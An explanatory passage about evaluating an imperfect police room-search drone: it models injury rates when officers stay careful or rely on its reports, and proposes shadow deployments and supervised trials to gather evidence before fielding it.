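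Whether an imperfect drone helps also depends on how officers respond to it. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 rooms are occupied, and the drone reports 56 of those as empty. Suppose the chance of injury on entering an occupied room is 1 per cent if the entry is careful and 10 per cent if it is unprepared. Assume, generously, that the team avoids injury whenever the drone finds the occupant.

| How the team searches | Expected injuries per 1,000 rooms |
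|---|---|
| No drone, every entry careful | 2.0 |
| Drone, every entry still careful | 0.56 |
| Drone, officers relax in rooms reported empty | 5.6 |
| Drone that meets the 1-in-100 requirement, officers relax | 0.2 |

The same imperfect drone could prevent most injuries or nearly triple them, depending on whether officers stay careful or rely on its reports. Under these assumptions, relying on the reports makes the team worse off if an unprepared entry is more than 3.6 times as dangerous as a careful one. The numbers are illustrative, but they give some support to a compromise in which a force fields the drone early as an extra source of information and waits for stronger evidence before letting officers relax.

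Hawkins and colleagues describe two ways to gather that evidence. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs in the real environment while people still rely on the established one. In a supervised trial, people use the system's advice but can override it, as in their example of clinicians testing an eye-disease system for six months. Police could keep using the drone's video while testing its automatic reports in a shadow deployment. The software would record a verdict for each room without showing it to the officers, who would search as usual and note where they found people.

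If one room in five were occupied, a force would need to search about 1,500 rooms, or 150 ten-room houses, to collect 299 occupied ones. The force would also learn how its officers perform without the automatic reports. Lee and colleagues note that developers often justify AI as no worse than existing practice, even though nobody has formally certified that practice either. A shadow deployment would at least measure the AI and existing practice on the same rooms.

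The records would still have gaps, because officers may also miss someone, occupants may move between the flight and the search, and police may choose to fly the drone mainly in easier buildings. Dense smoke and people trapped under furniture would probably be too rare in police searches to give useful results, so a force wanting to include them in the operating conditions would have to stage them.
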